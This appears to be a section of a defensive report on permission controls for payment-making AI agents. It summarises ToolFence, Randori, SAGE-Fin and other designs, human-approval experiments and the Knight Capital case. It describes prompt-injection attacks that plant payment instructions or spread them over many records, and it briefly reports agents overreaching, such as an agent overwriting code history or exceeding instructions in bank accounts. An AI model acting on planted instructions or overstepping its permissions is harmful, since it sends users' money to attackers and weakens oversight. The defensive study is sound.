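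1. The host keeps two lists of tools. The agent sees a catalogue that may contain descriptions written by suppliers. The enforcement point uses a separate manifest of reviewed tools, which records each tool's arguments, its effect label (such as READ, COMMUNICATION or FINANCIAL) and which arguments are sensitive. A language model produces these classifications from descriptions that the host controls.
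2. Before the agent reads any outside material, another language model turns the user's request into a plan of the actions the task needs. It sees only the request, the manifest and the tools' schemas. For any action that changes something, it must point to the words in the request that justify it. The enforcement point takes the effect labels from the manifest, so this model can't pass off a payment as a read.
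3. The plan restricts each sensitive argument to a value in the request or a trusted record, or to a value that a named tool returns. It also limits how many times the agent may make the call.
4. When the agent proposes a call, an ordinary program checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left. It reserves a use before the call goes out, and keeps it reserved if it can't find out whether the call succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend the same for spending allowances.
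5. If the agent needs something that the plan left out, a separate language model reviews whether the user's request justifies it. If it approves, the enforcement point adds the permission, and the agent has to propose the call again.

Li and colleagues illustrate the plan with a tool named send_money. When a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the plan permits one call, with BillPay as the recipient and 100 as the amount. A planted instruction to pay $100 to Mallory fails because the recipient differs. A second payment to BillPay fails too, because the agent has used its only permitted call.

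Invoices are harder because an employee's request to settle one may omit the supplier's account number and the amount, so the plan has to accept the values that read_invoice returns. That prevents an email from changing the recipient, but it doesn't expose a forged invoice. The limit on uses also counts calls within a task rather than the money that leaves in a day, so the company would still need its shared £20,000 counter.

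Li and colleagues don't say what happens to a tool that is missing from the manifest, but their design implies that the agent can't use it. The agent may find schedule_payment in the catalogue and propose it, but the planning model gave no permission for the tool because the tool was never in its input. The call is therefore blocked, and it can reach the reviewing model only if the host has registered an adapter, which is software that encodes the tool's arguments.

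Once the company adds schedule_payment to the manifest, labels it FINANCIAL, and marks its recipient and amount as sensitive, ToolFence can limit both as it does for send_money. As with Yan's proxy, a wrong label in the manifest would undermine every later check.

### How well ToolFence stopped attacks

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four collections of attacks. The table gives their results for the model Qwen3-max. The last two columns show how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

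| Collection | Where the attacker's instructions were | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, unprotected | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | In the data the agent reads | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB | In such data or in stored memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | In tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
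| AgentLAB | Spread over many records | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

ToolFence also stopped every AgentDojo attack on the other three models, none of which dates from 2026 either. It did worst on AgentLAB, where the attacks unfold over many steps. Between 20.1% and 38.3% of the AgentLAB attacks succeeded, depending on the model. An attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may then approve it.

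The MCPTox result is the most relevant to new tools, since any new tool comes with a description that its supplier wrote. Keeping supplier descriptions away from the planning model removes one route of attack. But the descriptions in MCPTox were in place from the start, and none of the four tests added a tool after the manifest was complete.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using Llama 3.3 70B and the ASB attacks. Without the limits on arguments, the share of successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the option to add permissions during a task, 4.8% of attacks succeeded, about the same as with the full system. But the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% for an unprotected agent. The steps missing from these plans used tools that the host already knew, so the 35.8%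 figure doesn't measure how blocking an unfamiliar tool would affect task completion.

Another test compared increasingly strict checks on recorded proposals from AgentDojo's banking tasks. Checking only the tool let through 89% of the forbidden proposals. Checking the source of the arguments reduced this to 85%, checking the stage of the task to 45%, and limiting the number of uses to 6%. The size of each drop largely reflects the mix of violations in the test. The researchers deliberately added many proposals that came at the wrong stage or exceeded the permitted number of uses, so the small gain from checking sources doesn't show that this check is unimportant.

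All five forbidden proposals that passed every check came from one task. The attacker's account number appeared in the user's request, which described it as a new landlord's account. ToolFence treats the request as trusted, so its checks accepted the number. The company would have the same problem if an employee believed a forged letter about new bank details and copied the details into a request. Rule 2 would not help if the agent only made the payment, but the requirement to pay only approved payees might.

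These checks cost some time. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, the average rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds per task.

### Two designs without measured results

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribute-based system that can manage many agents from one server. A small program attached to each agent reports every proposed call to the server and carries out the server's decision. A rule can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes, the arguments, the target address and the session's history. It can allow the call, deny it or send it to a reviewer.

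With these rules, the company could set a £5,000 limit on any tool with the attribute "moves money". It could also write Rule 2, if the session history went back far enough to include the change to the supplier's details. Luo and colleagues report no tests, and they don't explain how a new tool gets its attributes.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) separates registering a tool, which makes it visible to the model, from authorizing each call to it. Tools from an MCP server enter the same registry as local tools and pass through the same permission check, so a new tool can't avoid the check just because it came from outside.

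The check may still let the new tool through. Jin and colleagues write that Agentao blocks unknown tools, but their published procedure allows a call to a registered tool if no rule matches it and the tool isn't marked as needing confirmation. "Unknown" therefore seems to mean unregistered. Once schedule_payment was in the registry, an agent could call it unless a rule covered it or somebody had marked it for confirmation. To prevent this, the company would have to add default deny as its final rule.

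Jin and colleagues give three worked examples but no quantitative evaluation. In one, Agentao automatically sends a reply to a customer if a confidence score is at least 0.9. The model supplies this score as one of the arguments it proposes, so it can affect whether its own action needs review. A payment rule should instead use values that the host can verify, such as the amount and the payee's status.

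### Labels that travel with the data

The rules so far concern tools and their arguments. Information-flow control instead labels data by where it came from and who may read it. A program copies the labels to anything computed from that data, so an account number extracted from an untrusted email is also labeled untrusted. A payment tool can then refuse to pay an untrusted recipient even if the agent has summarized, copied or reformatted the email.

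Garby, Gordon and Sands built a programming language for agents that tracks these labels (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026). They proved that changing untrusted input can't change a value that the program still treats as trusted, although it can affect whether the program finishes. The proof covers programs that a language model writes while the agent is running, and the researchers checked it with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

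The Randori agent has a model write a complete program for the task before the model receives any real data. The model first practises on invented data with payment tools that do nothing. It then writes the final program, which runs on the real account. If the program has to interpret a document, it sends the text to a separate conversation with a model that can return an answer but can't call tools. The answer keeps the document's untrusted label.

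The researchers tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which combine 16 user requests with nine attacks. They ran each combination three times with each of three models: GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. Only 2 of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and on the same task. In that task, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's text.

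The labels explain only part of this result. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task did not include. Writing the program in advance generally blocks such attacks even without labels. For the other 47 combinations, Garby and colleagues also tested CaMeL, an earlier system with a similar structure, with its label checks turned off. It still resisted all 141 attacks with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. The attacks in this collection were therefore too weak to show how much the labels add.

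The label checks had a clearer effect on ordinary work. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of the banking tasks without its label checks and 38% with them. Randori completed 75% with its checks on, though 16 different tasks are too few to show that it does better than CaMeL without label checks.

Randori avoids most of the loss because its program may endorse untrusted data, which means declaring it trusted for a particular purpose. The model decides what to endorse before it sees the real data, so a planted instruction can't influence that decision. Removing endorsement reduced successful runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Endorsement also explains the two successful attacks. The agent had to trust the file's payment instructions to do what the user had asked, and the same attack failed when endorsement was removed.

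The company faces this choice with every invoice, as it did with SEAgent's policy against payments after untrusted content. It could take the supplier's account number from its own records and use the invoice only for the amount. Randori's rules require a trusted recipient for send_money but not a trusted amount, so this payment could go ahead without an exception. The company would still need a separate check for the £5,000 limit, because the labels record where an amount came from, not whether it is too large.

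### What somebody still has to write for each tool

The labels spread automatically, but Garby and colleagues wrote the conditions for using them by hand, with a policy for each of the eleven banking tools. For the tools that change something, the table shows which arguments must be trusted.

| Tool | Arguments that must be trusted |
|---|---|
| send_money | Recipient |
| schedule_transaction | Amount |
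| update_scheduled_transaction | Recipient and amount |
| update_password | New password |
| update_user_info | None listed |

The two tools that start a payment have different policies. If a program takes the recipient from an untrusted file, the policy for send_money blocks the payment, but the policy for schedule_transaction allows it as long as the amount is trusted. schedule_payment opened the same gap in the company's rules, and a condition tied to the effect label "moves money" would close it. Garby and colleagues say they deliberately simplified the policies for a demonstration, so the gap isn't a flaw in their proof.

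Somebody also has to label the data a tool returns. The language treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, which makes ordinary programs easier to write but is risky for new tools. If the company added a tool that fetches suppliers' web pages and forgot to label its output, a planted account number would count as trusted. The proof doesn't cover this mistake, because it assumes that incoming data is labelled correctly. Randori also needs a harmless practice version of each tool that changes something, or the model could make real payments while it practises.

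The eleven tools and their policies stayed fixed during the tests, so the results don't show how the agent would handle a new tool. A firm that expects to add tools could reverse the default and mark all output from unreviewed tools as untrusted. Some legitimate payments would then fail until someone reviewed the tool, but forgetting to label a tool's output as untrusted could no longer lead to a payment to an attacker's account.

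## Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

When no rule fits an action, many agent systems ask a person. For example, if schedule_payment has no label, the software shows the proposed payment to an employee, who allows or refuses it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them asked the user for approval at least sometimes, often with frequent prompts. The usual alternative was to have a language model review actions, which gave the user little control or visibility. Asking a person is a safe fallback only if people refuse the actions they should.

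### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan ran an experiment in August 2026 with 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions during a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

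Participants worked under one of three permission designs. In the first, they allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these four categories and ran automatically.

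| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In Yan's adjusted comparison, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had assigned some late recruits to the standing rules without randomization to even out the group sizes. Excluding them widened the gaps to 25.0 and 19.0 points but left only 16 people in the standing-rules group.

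Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the total time saved was too small to be reliable. Participants completed most of the required actions and reported feeling in control under all three designs.

### How "ask" postpones the decision

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 of them, choosing "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. "Never" and "allow" settle in advance what will happen when the agent proposes an action. "Ask" only postpones the decision until the agent is in the middle of a task and the user wants it done.

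The group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the remaining 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of those, so most of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules had been approved by a person.

It isn't clear why this group approved more than the others. People who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts in it, so those who did receive prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole gap, though. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 people received a prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action.

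Some participants also went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone how an assistant should handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a prompt about the matching overreach, and in 24 of those the participant approved it.

Answering "never" for private information would have blocked no legitimate actions, because both actions in that category were overreach. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". It was harder to set a rule for spending in advance. "Never" would have blocked the airport ride, and a spending limit high enough to allow the ride would also have allowed the two unwanted purchases, which cost $12 and $25. A rule would have had to refer to the purpose of the payment, as ToolFence's plans do.

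### From travel plans to supplier payments

Yan's participants had no professional duty to refuse and no real money at stake. Accounts-payable staff have training, written procedures and a reason to fear a mistaken payment, so they may refuse more. But they also see far more prompts than the 18 in an 11-minute session, and many come from routine work that is nearly always correct, which may make them refuse less. The experiment can't show which influence is stronger.

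The experiment also didn't include tools that arrived midway. Yan had assigned every action to a category beforehand and checked the assignments, so errors like those in the classifier test didn't affect the results. Yan's proxy asks the user when no rule exists, but in the experiment, actions without a rule ran without a prompt. Participants therefore never had to judge an unfamiliar kind of action that no rule covered. The prompts also plainly described the amount, recipient or data involved, whereas a real prompt for run_batch_file might show only a file name.

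### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about Anthropic's programming agent, describes the largest test. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

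Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start. The testers also had little at stake in the test environment. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer it compared with them. The data concern coding, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a finance department.

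In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. If a tired employee told an agent not to ask again about run_batch_file, the agent could run every later file without approval.

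Approvers can also miss errors when they aren't answering a stream of prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python worked on tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. Participants corrected the mistake in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they corrected the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

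A £3,200 payment to a forged account number can also look sound if the supplier is approved, the order matches and the amount is under the limit. Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The seven advanced programmers corrected 57% of hidden mistakes, compared with 17% for the six beginners, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These groups are tiny, but the results give some reason to expect trained finance staff to catch more mistakes than Yan's participants did.

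If attention runs out, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews and then gets worse, so that the probability of a correct decision on review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C at 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. These figures come from a simulation in which Turan assumed that reviewers get worse as they tire, and didn't measure the decline in people. An attacker could exploit such a decline by hiding one harmful request among dozens of routine ones. Turan excludes banking fraud from the argument because a firm eventually learns which payments were fraudulent and can measure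 whether people or software judge them better.

### Twenty new tools that default to "ask"

Suppose the company's supplier adds 20 unlabeled tools, and the enforcement point prompts an employee to approve every call to them. If the agent calls each tool ten times a day, the employee gets 200 prompts a day. Five agents with the same workload would produce 1,000.

Yan's participants with standing rules took about nine seconds per prompt. At that speed, 200 prompts take half an hour, but nine seconds is only long enough to read a sentence. It is too short to compare a payment with the invoice and the supplier's record. If the comparison takes two minutes, 200 prompts take 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full working day. An employee with other duties will have to approve most of them without reading them. Under Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would reach the lowest level of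 reliability at the 90th prompt, less than halfway through the day.

Labelling the tools takes time only once. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per tool, all 20 take five hours, as long as ten days of nine-second prompts. Suppose the reviewer finds that four tools can move money and the other 16 only produce reports from data the agent may already read. The company can let the 16 run without approval and keep asking the employee to approve uses of the four. That leaves 40 prompts a day, or 80 minutes at two minutes each, and the employee has time to check them properly. Until the review is finished, default deny blocks all 20 tools and produces no prompts.

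### Automated review in place of a person

Anthropic's classifier, a language model, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment, and this rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a worse result on 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped in real use, of which the classifier missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

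In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an employee who asks an agent to settle this month's invoices has not asked it to replace a supplier's account number when a payment bounces.

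The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results. This keeps it from reading instructions planted in an invoice, but also means it can't check whether an account number came from the supplier's record or was made up.

The system's response to a problem matters as much as its ability to detect one. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every overreach action to a person, and people approved 46% of them. Refusing all ten referred actions would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the airport ride. Claude Code refuses first and lets the agent look for another way, but it returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that keeps trying to make a forbidden payment could therefore still get its request to a tired employee.

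Firms should also check that a setting does what its name suggests. Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but the chatbot still created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

### What people notice that rules miss

People can stop an action because it looks odd, even if they can't say which rule it breaks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this with 22 people and 16 websites. Each website had one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Participants did half the tasks alone. For the other half, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent and could stop it.

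On ten of the 16 websites, a larger share of participants avoided the trap when they supervised the agent. The share was the same on four and smaller on two. They often avoided it without identifying the trick, because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, so nobody had to foresee the trick and write a rule against it.

However, much of this success was due to the agent. In a separate test without supervision, it avoided 11 of the 16 traps and paused to ask the user about the other five. On those five websites, 25% to 82% of supervising participants avoided the trap, depending on the design. Supervisors looked mainly at the option the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

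An accounts-payable clerk may know that a supplier closed last month or that the conference on an invoice never took place, but software can't apply a rule to facts that nobody has recorded. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also cites several systems in which people and agents together completed tasks better than agents alone. Anthropic makes automated review the default for most users but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

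### The second approver

Finance departments use human approval differently. Under separation of duties, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. The approver can open the invoice, check the supplier's bank details against the company's records, and phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the invoice arrived. The approver didn't start the task and is accountable for releasing the payment.

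Yan's participants had none of this. They saw only the system's description of the action, and they were supervising their own assistant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising one's own assistant is part of the problem, because the same person has to pursue a goal and judge every step the agent takes towards it. So when an agent asks the employee who gave it a task to approve an action, the company gets a confirmation from that same person, not a second approval. An employee who believed the forged letter about new bank details would see the forged account number in the prompt and think it was correct.

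The company could get closer to a real second approval by sending the prompt to someone else and showing them the payee's details from the supplier ledger, including when they were last changed and by whom. The agent's explanation would appear after those details or be left out. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and building deliberate pauses into the software, though they don't test these measures. None of the experiments above had a separate approver with independent records, so the advantage for agents' payments is an inference from how the control is meant to work. A second approver who received 200 prompts a day would probably tire as well.

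*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly choosing a form of oversight for each kind of sensitive action, such as transfers, deletions and outside messages. If a bank requires a person to authorize payments, the company could withhold schedule_payment until a reviewer has labelled it, and then send each payment to a second approver. The approver would only have to judge whether the company owes the supplier that amount, not what an unfamiliar tool might do.

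## Case reports from financial firms

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician left new software off one of its eight servers and nobody checked the installation. The software contained no AI, but the failure resembles tool drift because the same instruction ran different code on different machines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. A single case can show in detail how controls failed, but not how often such failures happen or which remedy would have worked.

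### The old flag at Knight Capital

Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2012, Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A yes-or-no flag on each order switched the new code on. The developers had reused this flag from Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers.

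Power Peg had relied on a counter that showed when the exchanges had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, the dormant code had no signal to stop once an order was filled.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight servers, but the technician missed one. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other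 investors also traded at distorted prices.

### Why Knight's limits did not stop the orders

Knight had several controls, but most checked orders before they reached the router. None compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

One control required an order's price to be within 9.5% of the market price. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened and were intended for the opening auction. It also didn't limit how many times the router could send an order.

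The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit almost at once. The limit wasn't connected to any software that could stop orders. Knight's main monitoring program showed positions only after the trades had happened, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. An employee therefore had to know the limit, notice the breach and act. The company's £20,000 daily cap would be just as weak if it appeared only in a report that somebody read in the evening.

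The SEC also found that some of Knight's position limits did not count orders that the router had sent but the exchanges hadn't yet filled. Zhou and Zhang close the same gap by reserving part of an allowance before a payment goes out.

Before the market opened that morning, starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the losses began, the technology team tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

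Knight had also reacted narrowly to an earlier incident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system and a check of the test data, but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Writing a new permission rule for each tool after it causes trouble similarly fails to address the risks from other tools.

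According to the SEC, having a second person check the installation could have prevented the losses. That is plausible, since the missing code was easy to find, but the SEC made this judgement in hindsight. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have helped even if nobody had noticed the eighth server, because it would have worked regardless of why the router was sending orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

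### SAGE-Fin's receipts

Knight's router kept sending orders because nothing rechecked whether each one was still needed just before it went out. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE-Fin, a system that makes this kind of check for financial agents. Its premise is that an agent can have correct information and still lack permission to act on it. For example, a fee schedule may be accurate but too old to support a promise to a customer.

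SAGE-Fin first translates an agent's proposal into a structured request. The request has a type, such as a fee quote or a live trade, and states what the agent wants to do, how large the action is, and which effects it must not have. The type determines what evidence the request needs. A live trade may need a current price, risk controls, an estimate of trading costs and the user's authorization. SAGE-Fin rejects any proposal it can't translate.

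Evidence that is missing, out of date or unapproved becomes "coverage debt", a recorded list of unmet requirements. The debt can reduce what the agent may do or block it altogether. A request for a live trade with a current price but no estimate of trading costs may become a paper trade, which is a simulation without real money. In symbols, the agent's authority at a given moment is

A = A_base ∧ A_coverage ∧ A_state ∧ A_regime,

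where ∧ selects the most restrictive value. The four terms reflect the type of request, the coverage debt, the current state of the account and its policies, and, optionally, market conditions. For trades, the values run from "blocked" through "diagnostic", "educational" and "paper trade" to "small live trade". Strong evidence on one term can't make up for a failure on another.

A request that passes receives a receipt. An adapter, the component that carries out the action, accepts only its own type of receipt, so a receipt that reserves money for a trade doesn't authorize the trade. The receipt contains hashes of the request and of the exact instruction, an expiry time, and conditions that must still hold. The adapter checks all of these again at the moment of use and blocks the action if the agent has changed the amount at all.

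### What schedule_payment would need

Tang and colleagues don't discuss the arrival of new tools as such, but their design implies that the company would have to supply four things before its agent could use schedule_payment:

1. An adapter that sends the instruction to the bank and accepts only a receipt for executing payments.
2. A request type, such as "supplier payment", with a list of the evidence it needs and the effects it forbids.
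3. Approved sources for that evidence, such as the invoice, the matching order and the record of who last changed the supplier's bank details. A model may propose a source or a check, but its proposal doesn't count until it has been through the approval process.
4. A separate receipt for each payment.

If the company has already defined "supplier payment" for send_payment, it can reuse the type and the evidence and needs only a new adapter. SAGE-Fin then works like a rule tied to effects. Rule 2 also fits, because the request can require evidence that the agent didn't change the supplier's details.

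If the adapter checks the receipt when the agent registers a payment with this tool, and the bank pays three weeks later, the supplier's details may have changed in between. The company would have to repeat the check on the payment date. With run_batch_file, a receipt could cover one exact file, so adding a payment to the file afterwards would invalidate the receipt. But SAGE-Fin would first have to read the file and translate every payment in it.

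The prototype also keeps no record of which receipts an agent has already used. It rejects a receipt presented for a different action, but an agent could use one receipt to pay the same £3,200 twice before the receipt expired.

### What the 616 cases test

Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases, 576 of them by systematically combining conditions such as the age of the evidence, the state of the market and the size of the trade. The prototype's decisions matched the written specification in all 616. This shows that the program does what its designers specified, but not that the specification is safe, because the same researchers wrote the rules, the cases and the expected answers. The cases also contain structured data rather than output from a language model, so they don't test whether SAGE-Fin can translate an agent's proposals correctly.

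The specification requires a refusal in 587 of the cases. Three simpler sets of rules, including one that checks for prohibited wording and the presence of evidence, each approved about half of these. A version of SAGE-Fin that checked receipts only when it issued them approved 61. In each of those 61 cases, a request that had passed at first no longer qualified by the time the agent tried to act, so the second check made a difference within this test. The full version, which includes that check, approved none of the 587, but this is true by definition because the full version determines which cases count as refusals.

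One part of SAGE-Fin has also run in a real business, a digital-asset platform the researchers don't name. It controlled replies to customers, but not payments or trades. An operational team separate from the developers reviewed it and was "strongly positive" about its usefulness and its fit with the platform's work. The platform let the researchers disclose who took part, what the review assessed and its general conclusion, but no figures, so readers can't tell how many replies SAGE-Fin blocked, how many of those were harmless, or what it missed.

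The researchers also describe three failures of the platform's earlier system. In one, an agent quoted a customer a fee from a general schedule without confirming the account status that the customer's own fee depended on. A second analyst agreed that the earlier system had caught none of the three failures. Tang and colleagues explain how SAGE-Fin's rules would have treated each case, but they worked this out afterwards without replaying the conversations. The platform approved only these three cases for publication, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

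### Access for banks' own agents

PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* summarizes an early account of agents inside banks, published by the Wall Street Journal in June 2025. BNY had one agent that checked payment instructions and another that found weaknesses in the bank's systems, wrote fixes and asked a manager to approve them. Neither had broad access to company information. JPMorgan Chase planned to decide case by case how much access to give its agents.

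Case-by-case decisions can work like default deny if the bank reviews each new tool, because schedule_payment then has to wait for approval. If the bank reviews only new agents, an agent that passed last year can receive schedule_payment from an approved server without another decision. The summary doesn't specify which JPMorgan intended.

### How four firms restricted outside agents

Banks have said more about their customers' agents. A customer can give an agent a banking password and ask it to manage the account through the bank's website. The agent can then use every function the website offers the customer, including any the bank adds later.

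In October 2026, four large firms restricted this practice. The National Law Review (2026) links the timing to Meta's launch several weeks earlier of Muse, a personal assistant that can act for its user. This table is based on its summary of the firms' measures.

| Firm | Agents that log in with a customer's password | What the firm still permits or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them. Under terms that take effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does | Reading data through providers such as Plaid |
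| Charles Schwab | Blocks them | Plans connections through which agents can read information but can't move money |
| Citigroup | Doesn't allow them to log in or make transactions | Limited reading through certain approved providers |
| Wells Fargo | Has no general block. Under terms that take effect on 24 November 2026, customers use agents at their own risk | Agents may act in the account, but the bank can limit or end their access at any time |

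Blocking agents and changing customer terms protect different parties. If Schwab recognizes an agent and blocks it, the agent can't move the customer's money through the website. Wells Fargo's terms treat an agent's transactions as the customer's own, which reduces the bank's liability but doesn't prevent mistaken payments. JPMorgan uses both measures. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told customers to understand that there is "a liability transfer" when they give an agent access, according to *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026).

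It isn't clear how well the blocks work. According to the National Law Review, an agent using a customer's password looks the same to a bank's systems as the customer. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that a banking source told Reuters banks usually detect and stop such transactions. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week. That count excludes any agents Schwab didn't recognize.

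On 22 October, Axios reported that banks had found agents operating inside customers' accounts. Some agents had apparently exceeded their instructions, and some had contacted banks' call centres. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents but told Axios it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through this activity, and its banking source cautioned against calling an agent's access unauthorized when the customer had willingly shared the password. The restrictions are therefore mainly a precaution, and the reports don't establish how often agents exceed their instructions.

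Bank of America also restricted agents' access while it worked on rules for who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to make sure a human authorizes money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The experiments with human approvers suggest that human authorization helps only if the customer has the time and information to judge each payment. In November, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reported that lawyers thought the use of agents could test existing consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

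### The case against blocking

David Sacks, a technology founder and investor, argues that most of the reported activity was customers asking agents to act for them, which may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. In remarks quoted in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he calls on banks to support agents that customers direct. His example is American Express, which has an authorized connection to Muse that lets customers grant, limit and withdraw access. Sacks accepts read-only access as an interim step and says banks should be careful about letting agents make transactions with a customer's password, so he disagrees with the banks mostly about what they should do after that.

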